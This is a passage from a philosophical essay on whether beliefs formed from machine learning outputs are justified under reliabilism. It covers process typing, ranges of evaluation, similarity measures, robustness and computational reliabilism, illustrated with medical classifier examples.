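Philosophers who discuss human vision have to guess at its algorithm. Developers of a learned model don't, because they have a file of all its parameters and can run it repeatedly on the same input or copy it to another machine. This should make the generality problem easier, and it does settle some questions. For example, we can say exactly when two hospitals are using the same model, though we could never say exactly when two doctors are using the same algorithm.

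Knowing how a model calculates its output doesn't tell us how to group its inputs when we assess its reliability. People can usually tell when poor light or distance makes their eyesight unreliable, and the types of visual process we find natural follow these conditions. The user of a classifier has no such signs, because the output label looks the same whether or not the classifier is reliable on that kind of input. The groups of cases that matter most to its reliability may have no names, and some may be impossible to describe except by listing the cases in them.

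Rules that type a process by the user's own thinking, such as Comesaña's, put good and bad readings in one type because the user cannot tell them apart. Beebe's rule separates them, but it keeps dividing until each type yields only true beliefs or only false ones. Lyons's rule could draw the division in the right place if we knew the network's internal organisation, but opacity usually prevents us from knowing it. Opacity is harmless to reliabilism once the type is fixed, but on Lyons's view we may need to understand the process to identify its type.

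### Prompts, settings, tools and updates

Language models have further sources of variation, many of them under someone's control. Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot whether two drugs are safe to take together. The process that produces her belief could be described as "asking the chatbot", or as asking a particular version of it, with particular instructions and settings, with or without a web search.

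Access to tools is the clearest case of a difference in type. A language model that multiplies two large numbers using only its training uses a different algorithm from one that sends them to a calculator. Similarly, a child who recalls that 7 × 8 = 56 uses a different algorithm from one who adds up seven eights. This difference can affect the results even when the model stays the same. For example, GPT-6 Astra solved three fewer of the 50 physics problems without web access.

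Prompts are harder to classify. Asking about a different drug changes the content of the question, but on Lyons's approach a change of content alone doesn't make a new process type. If it did, every question would have its own type. An instruction to work through the problem in steps may change the processing for questions of every kind, as a parameter does. Many changes of wording fall between these two cases. Adding "please" probably doesn't change the process in any way that matters, but the user can't be certain, because models sometimes respond unexpectedly to small changes.

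Sampling settings control how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. Without chance, the same prompt normally produces the same answer, so a process type that contains only that prompt has a success rate of either 0 or 100 percent, as with the classifier. With chance, the rate for a single prompt can fall anywhere in between. Suppose a chatbot is right on 92 percent of questions about drugs, but answers the doctor's question correctly in only 70 percent of runs. The process is reliable enough for her if its type is asking the chatbot about drugs, but not if its type is asking this particular question. She sees only one answer and can't tell from it that another run might have given a different one.

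The 70 percent figure is a genuine rate, which the narrowest type for the classifier never had, but Beebe's rule would still eliminate it. Software usually makes its random choices from a starting number, or seed, and only some seeds lead to the right answer. The seed is therefore statistically relevant, and once we divide the runs by seed, each type is again wholly right or wholly wrong.

Updates raise the question of whether a process remains the same when its parts change. Hatherley describes a doctor who enters a patient's details into a diagnostic system and gets one diagnosis. After an update, she enters identical details for another patient and gets a different one. The same can happen between two hospitals on the same day if each has updated its copy on local data. He uses the term *update opacity* for experts' inability to tell, by inspecting the model, why the current version gives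 a different output from a previous version for the same input. Adding data can make a model worse overall or for some groups, so the newer answer is not necessarily better.

On a strict reading of Lyons's rule, any change in the algorithm creates a new type, and most updates change at least the learned numbers. That seems too strict for an update that never alters an answer, but a more lenient rule needs some measure of how much change is too much. One candidate is the *compatibility score*, which Hatherley takes from work by Bansal and colleagues. It is the share of the cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose each version gets 90 of the same 100 cases right. If they fail on the same ten, the score is 1. If they have no failures in common, both are right on 80 cases, and the score is 80/90, or about 0.89. Both versions are 90 percent accurate, so a reliabilist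 who uses the whole set of cases would reach the same verdict about either, whether or not they count as one type, but the verdict could change completely for a narrower group of patients.

An update that makes a classifier more accurate can also make a process that includes the user's own judgement less reliable. Suppose the old classifier is right on 90 of 100 scans and wrong on the ten from patients with pacemakers. The doctor has noticed this, so she reads those ten scans herself, getting nine right, and accepts the classifier's label for the rest. 99 of her 100 beliefs are true. An update then raises the classifier's accuracy to 94 of 100, with no errors on the pacemaker patients but six on the others. The doctor hasn't heard about the update and carries on as before. She gets nine of the pacemaker patients and 84 of the others right, so 93 of her beliefs are true, down from 99.

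Hatherley reports that Bansal and colleagues found steep drops of this kind after updates, and that the drops lasted until users had learned how the new version behaved. If the provider doesn't announce an update, she has no reason to start learning this. She believes she is using the method that has worked for her all year, but on Lyons's rule she is using a different one.

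## The range of cases over which reliability is judged

Even if reliabilists agreed that the relevant type of process is "believing the classifier", they would still have to say which cases of that type count when we calculate its reliability. These cases are the *range of evaluation*. They might include every scan the classifier could receive, every scan it will actually receive, or only scans like the one on the doctor's screen.

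The philosopher Stefan Buijsman argues for a small range. His argument has two premises:

1. Over all possible inputs, almost every machine learning model is unreliable.
2. People can still get justified beliefs from some of these models.

If both are true, justification can't require reliability over all possible inputs. Buijsman uses machine learning as his example because its accuracy is easy to measure, but he thinks the conclusion holds for every belief-forming process.

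### Testing the premises

Most possible images are meaningless static, but a classifier with a fixed list of labels must still assign one to each image. Classifiers can also mislabel realistic images. In 2019 Alcorn and colleagues tested a vision model on vehicles in unusual positions, and it misclassified 97 percent of the possible poses. It labelled an overturned school bus a snowplough. Models also go out of date. When the Covid pandemic began, shoppers bought far more hand gel and face masks than demand forecasts had allowed for, and a sudden purchase of garden equipment stopped being a good sign of fraud.

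Newer models do better on images like those in the vision examples. The dragonfly on a yellow shovel that a model labelled "banana" comes from a set of photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues chose because the networks of the time misclassified them. A standard older network classified under 3 percent of the set correctly, but in 2021 OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, reached 77 percent. Current models that answer in sentences can also describe static as static. But new models have also made new mistakes. CLIP labelled an apple as an iPod when someone stuck a note reading "iPod" on it. And a better forecasting model trained on purchases from 2019 would still have failed to predict the rush for hand gel.

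The static matters less than it seems to, because Goldman's two readings of reliability cover actual uses and realistic possible ones, and neither includes giving static to a chest classifier. Human eyesight would also fail a test that included such inputs, since most possible patterns of light on the retina do not resemble anything recognizable.

Systems that are unevenly accurate on realistic inputs give Buijsman better evidence. Buolamwini and Gebru found in 2018 that software for classifying faces by gender was right about 99 percent of the time for white men, but as little as 65.3 percent of the time for darker-skinned women. If we judge the software's reliability over everyone it is used on, its poor results for some people could make a belief based on its classification of a white man's face unjustified.

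The second premise is harder to assess. Buijsman supports it with successes such as driving software on highways and simple models that beat people at pricing familiar kinds of house. But his argument concerns users who know almost nothing about the system, and in the most convincing examples of justified belief, people usually know the system has worked well. Many internalists would reject the premise for users who lack that knowledge. Reliabilists can accept it more easily, though perhaps because they are already thinking of the inputs the model normally gets. The argument is therefore unlikely to convert anyone to reliabilism, but it gives reliabilists a good reason not to use the widest range.

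### Athena, Fortuna and other possible worlds

Some reliabilists want a wider range. Their main example adapts a case that Goldman published in 1976. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Goldman's case as a crucial counterexample to his own earlier theory of knowledge. In it, Henry is driving through the countryside and points out a barn to his son. The barn is real, but the area is full of façades that look just like barns from the road. Most philosophers conclude that Henry doesn't know it is a barn.

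Henderson and Horgan (2006), in *Transglobal Reliabilism*, ask instead what makes a belief objectively justified. In their version, all the yellow buildings in the area are real barns and the façades are other colours. Athena has years of experience with barns but mistakes many of the façades for real ones. Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday, a yellow one, and now believes that every yellow building is a barn. Fortuna's method works perfectly in this area and Athena's often fails, yet Athena's beliefs seem to be the justified ones.

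Henderson and Horgan's explanation is that Athena's method is *transglobally* reliable, meaning it works across a wide range of the environments a person could experience. Because the method has been corrected by experience, it should work in most of them. But "most" can't be defined by counting, since there are infinitely many possible environments, and Henderson and Horgan accept that there is no way to measure the volume of a set of them either.

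Peter Graham objects that this requirement is too strict even for perception. Some birds recognise a mate by the colour of its beak, which works where they live but would fail in many other possible environments. He thinks that justification requires reliability that is not accidental, and that Fortuna's beliefs are unjustified because her method is reliable only by luck.

### What is normal for a model

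In *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, Graham judges reliability over normal conditions, a notion based on a theory of functions that goes back to Larry Wright. Hearts exist today partly because past hearts pumped blood, so pumping blood is their function. Normal conditions for a thing are the conditions in which it acquired its function. Functions can come from trial-and-error learning as well as from evolution, so a classifier could plausibly get one from training.

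Buijsman objects to defining a classifier's normal conditions as anything sufficiently similar to its training data, because training data often leave out normal cases. Vision models have misread a stop sign with a few strips of tape on it as a speed limit sign. Signs like that are a normal part of a street, even if the developers collected no pictures of them. A training set of only white male faces doesn't match any normal environment.

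The designers' intentions are a poor guide to the range of cases, because designers can be too ambitious or too modest. GPT-3's developers probably meant to build a larger version of their previous language model, and its range of abilities surprised them. It would be odd if a user's belief were unjustified just because nobody had planned for her question. The everyday idea of a normal case doesn't help either, because most faces are normal and the gender-classification software was highly accurate on only some of them.

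Graham thinks a process can still justify beliefs outside normal conditions if it works the way it did when it acquired its function. A fixed classifier performs the same calculation everywhere, so if reliability in its training conditions were enough, the doctor's belief could be justified at any hospital, however often the classifier was wrong there. Graham's comparison with money counts against this, although he aims it at a simpler defence of the same idea. The fact that his Scottish banknotes would buy coffee in Glasgow doesn't make them worth anything in a New Jersey café.

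### Similar content and similar input

On Buijsman's proposal, the range should contain cases that resemble the one being judged in two respects, regardless of where people use the process. The content of the belief should be similar, because models are better at some labels than others. Wong, Wang and Hryniowski found that vision models recognised teapots, cats and hammers well but did badly with screens and printers. The input should also be similar, so for a white man's face we judge the software on faces like his. We consider only plausible changes, such as a different nose but not a third eye. Finally, the process must be reliable over this range for a reason and not by accident.

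For content, Buijsman counts the cases in which the process produces a similar belief and, to include misses, those in which it should have produced one. Of the 1,000 patients at the new hospital, the classifier correctly flagged 160, wrongly flagged 106 and missed 40. If we ignore the restriction on inputs for now, the range for "this patient has pneumonia" contains 160 + 106 + 40 = 306 patients. The classifier is right about 160 of them, or 52 percent. For "no pneumonia" the figure is 694 out of 840, or 83 percent.

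Both figures are necessarily below the classifier's overall accuracy of 85 percent. With only two labels, every mistake is either a false alarm or a miss for each label, so the range keeps all the mistakes and drops only correct answers. This seems too harsh, because the 40 missed patients are a good reason to distrust a negative label, but it is hard to see why they should weaken a belief based on a positive one.

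Buijsman leaves the account of "non-accidental" reliability for later work, and shortcuts make such an account hard to give. A classifier that detects portable scanners looks a lot like Fortuna with her yellow barns. But its success at the test hospital isn't an accident in Graham's sense. Training kept the shortcut because it gave right answers there.

### Measuring similarity

As an example of how to measure similarity between inputs, Buijsman cites a formula that Wachter and colleagues used in 2017 to find the smallest change to a person's details that would change a decision:

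dist(x, x′) = the sum over all variables k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of variable k. To get it, we find the median of k in some reference group, calculate each member's distance from it, and take the median of those distances. Dividing by MADₖ stops variables with large values, such as income, from outweighing the rest.

Suppose a program predicts pneumonia from three measurements, and the reference group has five patients.

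| | Age | Temperature (°C) | Oxygen saturation (%) | Distance from the doctor's patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference group | 30, 50, 60, 70, 75 | 36.8, 37.5, 38.0, 38.5, 39.5 | 88, 92, 94, 96, 98 | |
| Median | 60 | 38.0 | 94 | |
| MAD | 10 | 0.5 | 2 | |
| Doctor's patient | 70 | 38.5 | 92 | 0 |
| Patient A | 60 | 38.0 | 94 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Patient B | 40 | 38.5 | 92 | 3 + 0 + 0 = 3 |
| Patient C | 70 | 38.5 | 86 | 0 + 0 + 3 = 3 |

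The ages in the reference group are 30, 10, 0, 10 and 15 years from the median, so the MAD for age is 10. All three patients are equally similar to the doctor's patient under the formula. A doctor would disagree, since A is a slightly milder case and C is dangerously short of oxygen. The formula doesn't reflect this difference because it adjusts for each variable's spread but not its medical importance.

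The distances also depend on the reference group, which someone has to choose because the formula doesn't determine it. If the patients come from a ward where the MAD for age is 5, B's distance rises to 6 and A's to 4, while C's stays at 3.

The formula is harder to apply to images. If a pixel near the edge is black in most of the reference scans, its MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero. Vandenburgh points out that moving a patient a few centimetres barely changes the situation but can greatly change the distance between two images, because their pixels no longer line up. Conversely, if someone hacks the hospital's records and replaces a healthy patient's scan with a sick patient's, the images are identical but the situations are very different.

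Cases that are similar to a person may also not be similar to the model. Changing one pixel can change a classifier's label, even though no doctor would notice the difference. We could instead measure similarity by the features the model uses. For a classifier that detects portable scanners, all scans from those machines would then count as similar. That would help expose the shortcut, but we usually can't tell which features an opaque model uses.

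*Reliabilism and Defeat* (2025) treats similarity as something reliabilists can adjust to fit clear cases. In its main example, Una and Bianca each take a temperature on Mars with a reliable thermometer. Bianca then takes a second reading and ignores it, although it disagrees with the first. Her first belief seems to become unjustified, even though the second reading played no part in causing it. The paper's solution is to let the evidence a person ignores affect which beliefs count as similar to hers. This method is reasonable when we have firm judgements to fit, but we have few about which chest scans a neural network should treat as similar.

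### How large, and where?

Whether the belief is justified can depend on the size of the range. Suppose the program was right about 19 of the 20 tested patients within distance 1 of the doctor's patient, 176 of the 200 within distance 3, and 828 of the 900 within distance 6. Its success rates are 95, 88 and 92 percent. If the required rate is 90 percent, the belief is justified when the range extends to distance 1 or 6, but not 3.

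Buijsman wants a "reasonably large" range of cases. It must be large enough that someone who adds instead of multiplying doesn't count as reliable about 2 × 2, and small enough that the reliability of a bird's recognition of its parents doesn't depend on how it would react to cardboard cutouts. He also insists that we choose the range without looking at how reliable the process is over it. These limits are sensible, but many ranges satisfy them, and much of the generality problem returns as the question of how far from the actual case the range should extend.

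The classifier classified 55 percent of intensive-care scans correctly at the new hospital with many heart failure patients, compared with 80 percent at the test hospital. Scans from the two hospitals looked alike, so a measure of distance between scans can't separate them by hospital. The range for the doctor's scan therefore includes similar scans from both hospitals, and the classifier's reliability over that range depends on how many come from each.

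Buijsman accepts something like this for Athena. Her beliefs in the region of façades are unjustified if the region is large and varied enough to fill the whole range, but they remain justified if it is small. By the same reasoning, the doctor's belief could become justified because *other* hospitals treat fewer people with heart failure. Adding the hospital as a variable would avoid this result but bring the range back towards the deployment distribution.

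An unusual input may have no tested neighbours. Suppose a test case counts as a neighbour if each of its variables falls in the same tenth of the scale as the patient's. With three independent, evenly spread variables, about one test case in 1,000 is a neighbour. With ten, it is about one in ten billion. Real variables are correlated, so neighbours are usually more common than this, but a scan has so many pixels that they may still be rare. For the children at the new hospital, staff could widen the range until it included adults from the test set, but the resulting figure would measure reliability for adults.

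### Safety and knowledge

Knowledge seems to require more than a high success rate in similar cases. According to the *safety* condition, which Timothy Williamson and Ernest Sosa developed, a person knows something only if she could not easily have been wrong, meaning that there is no close case in which she forms the same belief in the same way and it is false. The person who looks at the stopped clock at 8:14 fails this condition because a minute later she would have formed the same belief and been wrong. Henry fails it because he could easily have pointed at a façade.

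Beddor notes that a safe belief has to be true, but a justified one does not. A belief is safe only if there are no errors in the close cases, whereas reliabilism allows a justified belief to have a few. This may be why Athena's beliefs can seem justified in a place where Henry lacks knowledge.

Vandenburgh argues that a model is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. High accuracy doesn't guarantee this. If 2 percent of patients have a disease, a program that always answers "no" is right 98 percent of the time, but its answers don't depend on the patients. A safe model, however, may make some use of an irrelevant feature. Vandenburgh imagines a model that reports whether x is 0 or 1, where y is an irrelevant feature that is also 0 or 1. The model calculates z = x + 0.3xy and answers "1" if z is above 0.5. Although y affects z, the answer is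 always right because z is 0 whenever x is 0 and at least 1 whenever x is 1.

Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility is close when its probability, given the model's output, is above some threshold, so closeness depends on where people use the model. Suppose a Covid detector also labels SARS patients "Covid". Where SARS is very rare, its "Covid" labels can be safe. Where 25 of every 125 patients it flags have SARS, none of these labels is safe, including the 100 correct ones, because each correctly labelled patient could easily have been a SARS patient. Deliberate attacks likewise matter only when they are probable enough. People can disguise a mule as a zebra, but visitors to an ordinary zoo can still know that they are looking at zebras.

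Knowledge is a demanding standard for a diagnostic tool, because doctors have to treat people on weaker evidence than knowledge requires. If one in twenty positive labels is wrong and a 5 percent chance of error counts as a close possibility, no doctor can know from a label alone that her patient has pneumonia.

### Hornischer's theorem

Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves a limit on the related demand that a model's trustworthy behaviour should survive small changes to its input. Let φ be a behaviour, such as labelling a scan "pneumonia". The model shows φ *robustly* on an input, written □φ, if it shows φ on every relevantly similar input, and we write ◇φ if it shows φ on at least one such input.

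Suppose, for simplicity, that we can turn any realistic scan into any other through a continuous series of realistic scans, and that two scans are similar if they are closer than some fixed distance. We can then change a scan that the classifier labels "pneumonia" into a healthy one in steps smaller than that distance. If every "pneumonia" label is robust, the second scan gets the same label as the first, the third the same as the second, and so on to the healthy scan. The classifier must therefore label either every scan "pneumonia" or none of them.

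The main theorem doesn't need the continuous series or any particular definition of similarity. It assumes some basic rules of logic and four principles:

- *Factivity*: if the model shows a behaviour robustly, it shows it.
- *Robustness*: whenever the model shows a trustworthy behaviour, it shows it robustly.
- *Countermodels*: if the model fails to show a trustworthy behaviour on some input, there is an input on which it robustly fails to show it.
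- *Moore-closure*: if φ is trustworthy, so is "φ or robustly not φ".

By the theorem, given these principles, ◇φ ↔ □φ holds for every trustworthy φ. This means that if the model shows a trustworthy behaviour on at least one input similar to a given one, it shows that behaviour on all such inputs, so a trustworthy behaviour has no decision boundary.

For the proof, suppose the model doesn't show φ on some input but does on a similar one. Then "φ or robustly not φ" is false on the first input. This behaviour is trustworthy by Moore-closure, so by Countermodels there is an input on which the model robustly fails to show it. On that input the model robustly doesn't show φ, and there is also robustly a similar input on which it does. By Factivity such a similar input exists, which contradicts the model's robustly not showing φ. So ◇φ implies φ. Robustness gives the step from φ to □φ, and Factivity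 gives the converse.

Hornischer thinks we should give up a principle rather than accept this result, and suggests dropping Countermodels. We could avoid the result by shrinking the distance within which inputs count as similar as they get closer to the boundary, but this standard would be too weak. A typical network that reports a stop sign when its score is above 0.9 would count as robust however badly it was trained, because a small enough change to an input that scores above 0.9 always leaves the score above 0.9. A more promising standard requires only that similar inputs show the behaviour with high probability.

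This last version is close to reliabilism, which also requires success in most cases, not all. But robustness requires only that a label stay the same, not that it be true, so a program that labels every scan "pneumonia" is perfectly robust. A good classifier has to change its label somewhere between a sick lung and a healthy one. A doctor whose patient's scan falls near that point may still have a justified belief if most of the labels in the relevant range are correct.

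## Computational reliabilism and its reliability indicators

The doctor at the new hospital can't calculate the classifier's success rate over a range that includes her own patients, because nobody has checked its labels on their scans. Defenders of computational reliabilism argue that people can judge a computational process reliable on other grounds, such as how its developers built and tested it, what scientific knowledge they put into it, and how other experts have received it.

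### The version for simulations

Durán and Formanek developed computational reliabilism in 2018 for computer simulations, such as models of epidemics. According to their principle, a belief about a simulation's results is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation. This applies Goldman's principle to a narrower class of processes and beliefs. Their main addition is a list of four grounds for judging a simulation reliable.

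*Verification and validation* are two kinds of test. Verification checks that the program solves its underlying mathematical model without bugs or large rounding errors. Validation compares the results with real-world measurements. In the engineering literature that Durán and Formanek draw on, validation also includes working out how far the measured accuracy extends to the conditions in which people will use the model.

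*Robustness analysis* compares models built in different ways. If the models agree on a result, that result is less likely to come from one model's simplifications. Ajelli and colleagues, for example, compared two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other whole populations linked by travel. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the share of people infected was 5 to 10 percent higher in the second. Ajelli and colleagues traced the difference to the second simulation's assumption that people within each population mix evenly.

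The other two sources are a *history of successful and failed implementations*, from which developers learn what techniques work, and *expert knowledge*. Experts choose a simulation's assumptions and judge whether its results fall within a plausible range. Durán and Formanek consider expertise a weaker source than verification and validation because it can be idiosyncratic, but in climate science they give it more weight than validation because data are scarce. They offer no way to measure the strength of any source.

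Durán and Formanek also depart from Goldman, who thought a reliable process could justify a belief even if nobody had reasons to think the process reliable. They accept this for beliefs in a simulation's results, but add that a researcher who considers a verification method reliable has to give reasons for thinking so. Otherwise, they argue, the theory could not explain why scientists put so much effort into verification. A simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated, for instance, may need a random starting distribution of households. If the random number generator is faulty, researchers can't trust the results. The simulation's reliability therefore depends on a chain of other reliable processes, and Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where the chain ends.

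Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied the theory to medical software. In their example, a program calculates chemotherapy doses, and medical staff are justified in trusting a dose because the program is reliable. They also observed that the conditions for reliable use vary between institutions.

### Three types of indicator

*Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) applies computational reliabilism to machine learning. It defines a person as justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm produces true outputs most of the time, and people must have specified, coded and maintained it using reliability indicators to make it do so. Durán understands "most of the time" as a propensity, so a lucky record is not enough. He also counts an output as true if it is adequate for the purpose at hand.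 The definition in the published version (Durán 2026) refers to a reliable "algorithmic system" because he wants to include the social and technical setting.

He compares the indicators to our reasons for relying on a microscope. Its makers used the laws of optics to build and calibrate it, its users know what they are looking for, and other scientists are competent to accept or reject what the users report. He divides the indicators for algorithms into three types.

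*Technical performance* covers accuracy, error rates, how developers collected the data, which architecture they chose, and whether they tested the algorithm on unfamiliar kinds of data. It now also includes the history of implementations. Durán's negative example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses. Its makers had tested the software too little, the error messages were cryptic, and the machine had no backup mechanism to prevent a software fault from causing harm.

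*Computer-based scientific practice* concerns the connection between an algorithm and established knowledge. Durán's example is BenevolentAI, a system that researchers used in 2020 to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for Covid. It searches a network of known relations between diseases, genes and drugs. Durán imagines a twin system that proposes a drug from patterns in the data alone, which he calls "just a bunch of data analysis". He thinks no one would be justified in believing the twin's output without support from clinical trials and existing knowledge about Covid. This type of indicator also includes the expertise of everyone involved, since a chemist may notice a mistake that a programmer has missed.

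The *social construction of reliability* is the process by which scientists and others debate an algorithm, try to replicate its results, and accept or reject them. After the baricitinib announcement, other researchers warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against viruses such as herpes. The team that had proposed the drug largely accepted the concern about patients with weak immune systems, so the debate helped establish which patients the recommendation was suitable for.

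Durán also discusses a model that predicted how patients with pneumonia would fare. It rated patients with asthma as low risk, which was statistically correct given the care they received. Physicians, however, expected predictions that assumed the same care for everyone. If a hospital sent these patients home because of their low scores, they might lose the care that had kept their risk low. Durán concludes that good technical performance and a sound scientific basis are both necessary for an algorithm to be reliable, but not sufficient even together.

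### The classifier of "criminal" faces

Durán's main argument against relying on accuracy alone concerns a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016. They used about 1,850 ID photographs, about 1,120 of people without criminal convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted or were wanted. The network sorted the faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" with a score of 0.954. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, so it had not simply memorised the photographs. They also tried to rule out effects of lighting, camera angle and clothing. They then announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

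The score is an AUROC, which measures how well the network ranks the faces. Durán misreads it as meaning that the network classified about 95 percent of them correctly. The share of correct labels also depends on the cutoff. With a low enough cutoff, the network would label everyone a criminal and be right about 39 percent of the time, but its AUROC would still be 0.954.

Even if the network were right about 95 percent of the people in each group, few of its "criminal" labels might be correct in ordinary use. Suppose one in 100 people in a city is a criminal in Wu and Zhang's sense. Among 10,000 people, the network would correctly flag 95 of the 100 criminals and wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900. Only 95 of its 590 "criminal" labels, or about 16 percent, would be true. A plain reliabilist can therefore reject a belief based on such a label without appealing to any other indicator.

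The indicators are more useful to someone who has only the test score and has to guess how the network will perform elsewhere. Durán objects that the network's categories have no connection to the psychology, sociology or law of crime. If nobody knows why a face should reveal a conviction, the network is more likely to have learned a shortcut. For instance, the police might have photographed one group with a different camera, and the network might have learned to recognise the camera. Such a network would also have failed when Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random, so that check could not expose the shortcut. The indicators give us a reason to doubt that the result will hold for new photographs, which accuracy alone does not.

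But Durán goes further and says that Wu and Zhang have no justification for believing, from facial traits alone, that someone is a criminal, however accurate their algorithm is. This is hard to reconcile with his definition, because if nearly all the network's labels were true in actual use and would remain so in realistic circumstances, it would produce true outputs most of the time. He could reply that "criminal" is a social category with no settled meaning, so many of the labels are neither true nor false. This reply works if "criminal" means a type of person, but not if it means someone who has been convicted or is wanted.

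His comparison with Ptolemy's astronomy has a similar problem. Ptolemy's model predicted the positions of the planets well but was wrong about how they move. An astronomer who used it could have justified beliefs about where Mars would appear, but not about its orbit. Similarly, the lack of a scientific basis is a stronger objection to Wu and Zhang's "law" than to a label that has proved accurate in use.

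### The indicators at the new hospital

The table applies the indicators to the pneumonia classifier, with an example of the evidence each might provide.

| Indicator | Possible evidence | Bearing on the new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | The installed copy gives the same labels as the developers' copy | Shows that it is the same classifier, but not that it is accurate there |
| Validation | High score on held-out scans from the test hospital | Weak unless patients and scans are similar |
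| Robustness | Accuracy stays high when developers imitate other scanners | Useful if they imitated the new hospital's scanners |
| History of implementations | Results from other hospitals | Stronger if the hospitals are numerous and varied |
| Developers' expertise | Experienced radiologists labelled the training scans | Says little about the new hospital's patients |
| Local expertise | The hospital's radiologists know that many patients have heart failure | Suggests where errors will occur, but not how many |
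| Scientific basis | The software crops each scan to the lungs | Rules out shortcuts outside the lungs at any hospital |
| Scientific debate | Critics have published cases in which the classifier fails | Useful if the hospital has similar patients |

Cropping the scans would have removed the space above the shoulders that misled the Covid detector, but it would not help with heart failure, because that haze is inside the lungs. The history of implementations may even count against the classifier, since similar models have become less accurate after being moved to a new setting.

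Agreement between two networks is weaker evidence than agreement between two differently built simulations, because both networks may have learned the same shortcut from the same hospital's scans.

Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. His example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. He describes it as a success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the judgement of local doctors. The example is weaker than it looks, because agreement with local doctors is not the same as being right, and he also mentions reports that many of IBM's claims were exaggerated. Still, it shows that a system's good reputation in one country is little evidence that it will be reliable in a hospital in another.

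Expert knowledge may be the best evidence available at the new hospital, as Durán and Formanek think it often is in climate science, but the best available evidence can still be weak. The radiologists can predict that heart failure will cause the classifier to make errors, but they can't tell from this whether it will classify 80 percent of intensive-care scans correctly or only 55 percent.

### How much an indicator is worth

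Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, raises three problems for the theory. One is explaining how warrant passes from an indicator to the algorithm's outputs, and which properties give an algorithm credit for reliability. Durán describes indicators as having a "reliability-conferring property", but he doesn't discuss what the property is or how it works. An excellent team can build a poor classifier, so we need to know how strong the team's excellence is as evidence that its classifier is reliable.

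Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) reply in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that claims of reliability need support from many indicators, and that developers should report these indicators in a checklist so that others can contest them. Using many indicators helps only if they provide separate evidence.

Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the classifier is reliable enough for its patients. It then learns that the classifier has three indicators, each three times as common among classifiers that work at a new hospital as among those that don't. If the indicators are independent in both groups, the odds that the classifier is reliable enough rise from 1:1 to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27:1, a probability of about 96 percent. But if all three depend on the same test at the old hospital, they may count as only one piece of evidence, which would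 raise the odds to 3:1, a probability of 75 percent.

Durán gives no rule for weighing indicators or for deciding between them when they conflict. He acknowledges this, and thinks an indicator's importance depends on the context and on the aims and values of the people involved. That is reasonable as a description of scientific practice. But it means two hospital managers can agree about every indicator and still disagree about whether the classifier is reliable, and the theory does not settle which of them is right.

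Grote, Genin and Sullivan worry that computational reliabilism presupposes what it should provide. One way to develop this worry is to consider how someone would find the factor of three in the example. They would have to take many classifiers, some with the indicator and some without, and measure how accurate each was at new hospitals. So we can't know that something is a reliability indicator until we have some other way of finding out which algorithms are reliable.

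A defender can answer that we need this other method for only a sample of algorithms. Doctors learned which symptoms indicate pneumonia by comparing them with better evidence, and can now use the symptoms when that evidence is missing. Indicators could work the same way. But the argument then becomes a track-record argument in which each classifier is one case, so the sampled classifiers have to be representative of the one at the new hospital.

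### Looking inside and explaining errors

Alvarado also objects that an artefact's internal features are indispensable to its reliability. The two classifiers discussed earlier, one of which detects haze in the lungs and the other portable scanners, have identical records at the test hospital and could have the same developers, training data and test scores. They differ internally, and this difference affects their accuracy as soon as a hospital uses its scanners differently.

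Defenders of computational reliabilism accept some internal evidence. Durán and Jongsma add transparency, meaning information about a system's inner workings, to the list of indicators. Ferrario and colleagues treat access to internal properties as one part of the case for reliability, and often an optional one. This concession is sensible, but it weakens the claim that external indicators can substitute for understanding the algorithm. In this example, nobody could tell the two classifiers apart without examining their inner workings or testing them where the portable scanners are used differently.

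Alvarado's remaining challenge is *error-related opacity*, the difficulty of understanding the errors of an opaque system. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) divides errors into miscalculations, unsuitable methods, and changes in the environment, based on a remark by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For example, a system that recognises people by the curve of their mouths will probably fail when they start wearing masks. Pearl points out that users of deep learning often can't tell which kind of error has occurred.

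If the doctor finds three wrong labels in one week, she needs to know what caused them before she can decide how far to believe the next one. A fault in the installed copy might affect every patient, while a change in the environment might affect only those with heart failure. Ferrario and colleagues respond by counting monitoring, procedures for referring difficult cases, and control of updates as social indicators. These practices can reveal that errors have become more common even when nobody can explain why. But the new hospital has to carry them out itself, because monitoring at the test hospital won't detect errors at the new one.

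### The user as part of the process

In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue that Durán and Formanek assess the reliability of the wrong process. An algorithm produces an output, but a person has to interpret it before there is a belief. The process whose reliability matters therefore includes the person.

Their main example is a rescue robot from KIARA, a research project on helping emergency services deal with hazards such as dirty bombs. Its screen might display "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's weaknesses will be more careful. Suppose that 80 of 100 such labels are correct. The inexperienced operator accepts them all, so 80 percent of her beliefs are true. The experienced operator suspends judgement on 25 labels she finds doubtful, of which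 18 are wrong and seven are right. Of the 75 labels she accepts, 73 are correct, which is about 97 percent. If reliability requires at least 90 percent true beliefs, only the experienced operator's process is reliable, even though both use the same software.

The robot also maps radiation. The map is designed to show radiation from solid objects, so it can miss other contamination in a laboratory. Gamma rays can also mask alpha and beta radiation. A police officer who doesn't know this could believe that an unmarked area is safe, even though the map is working as its developers intended.

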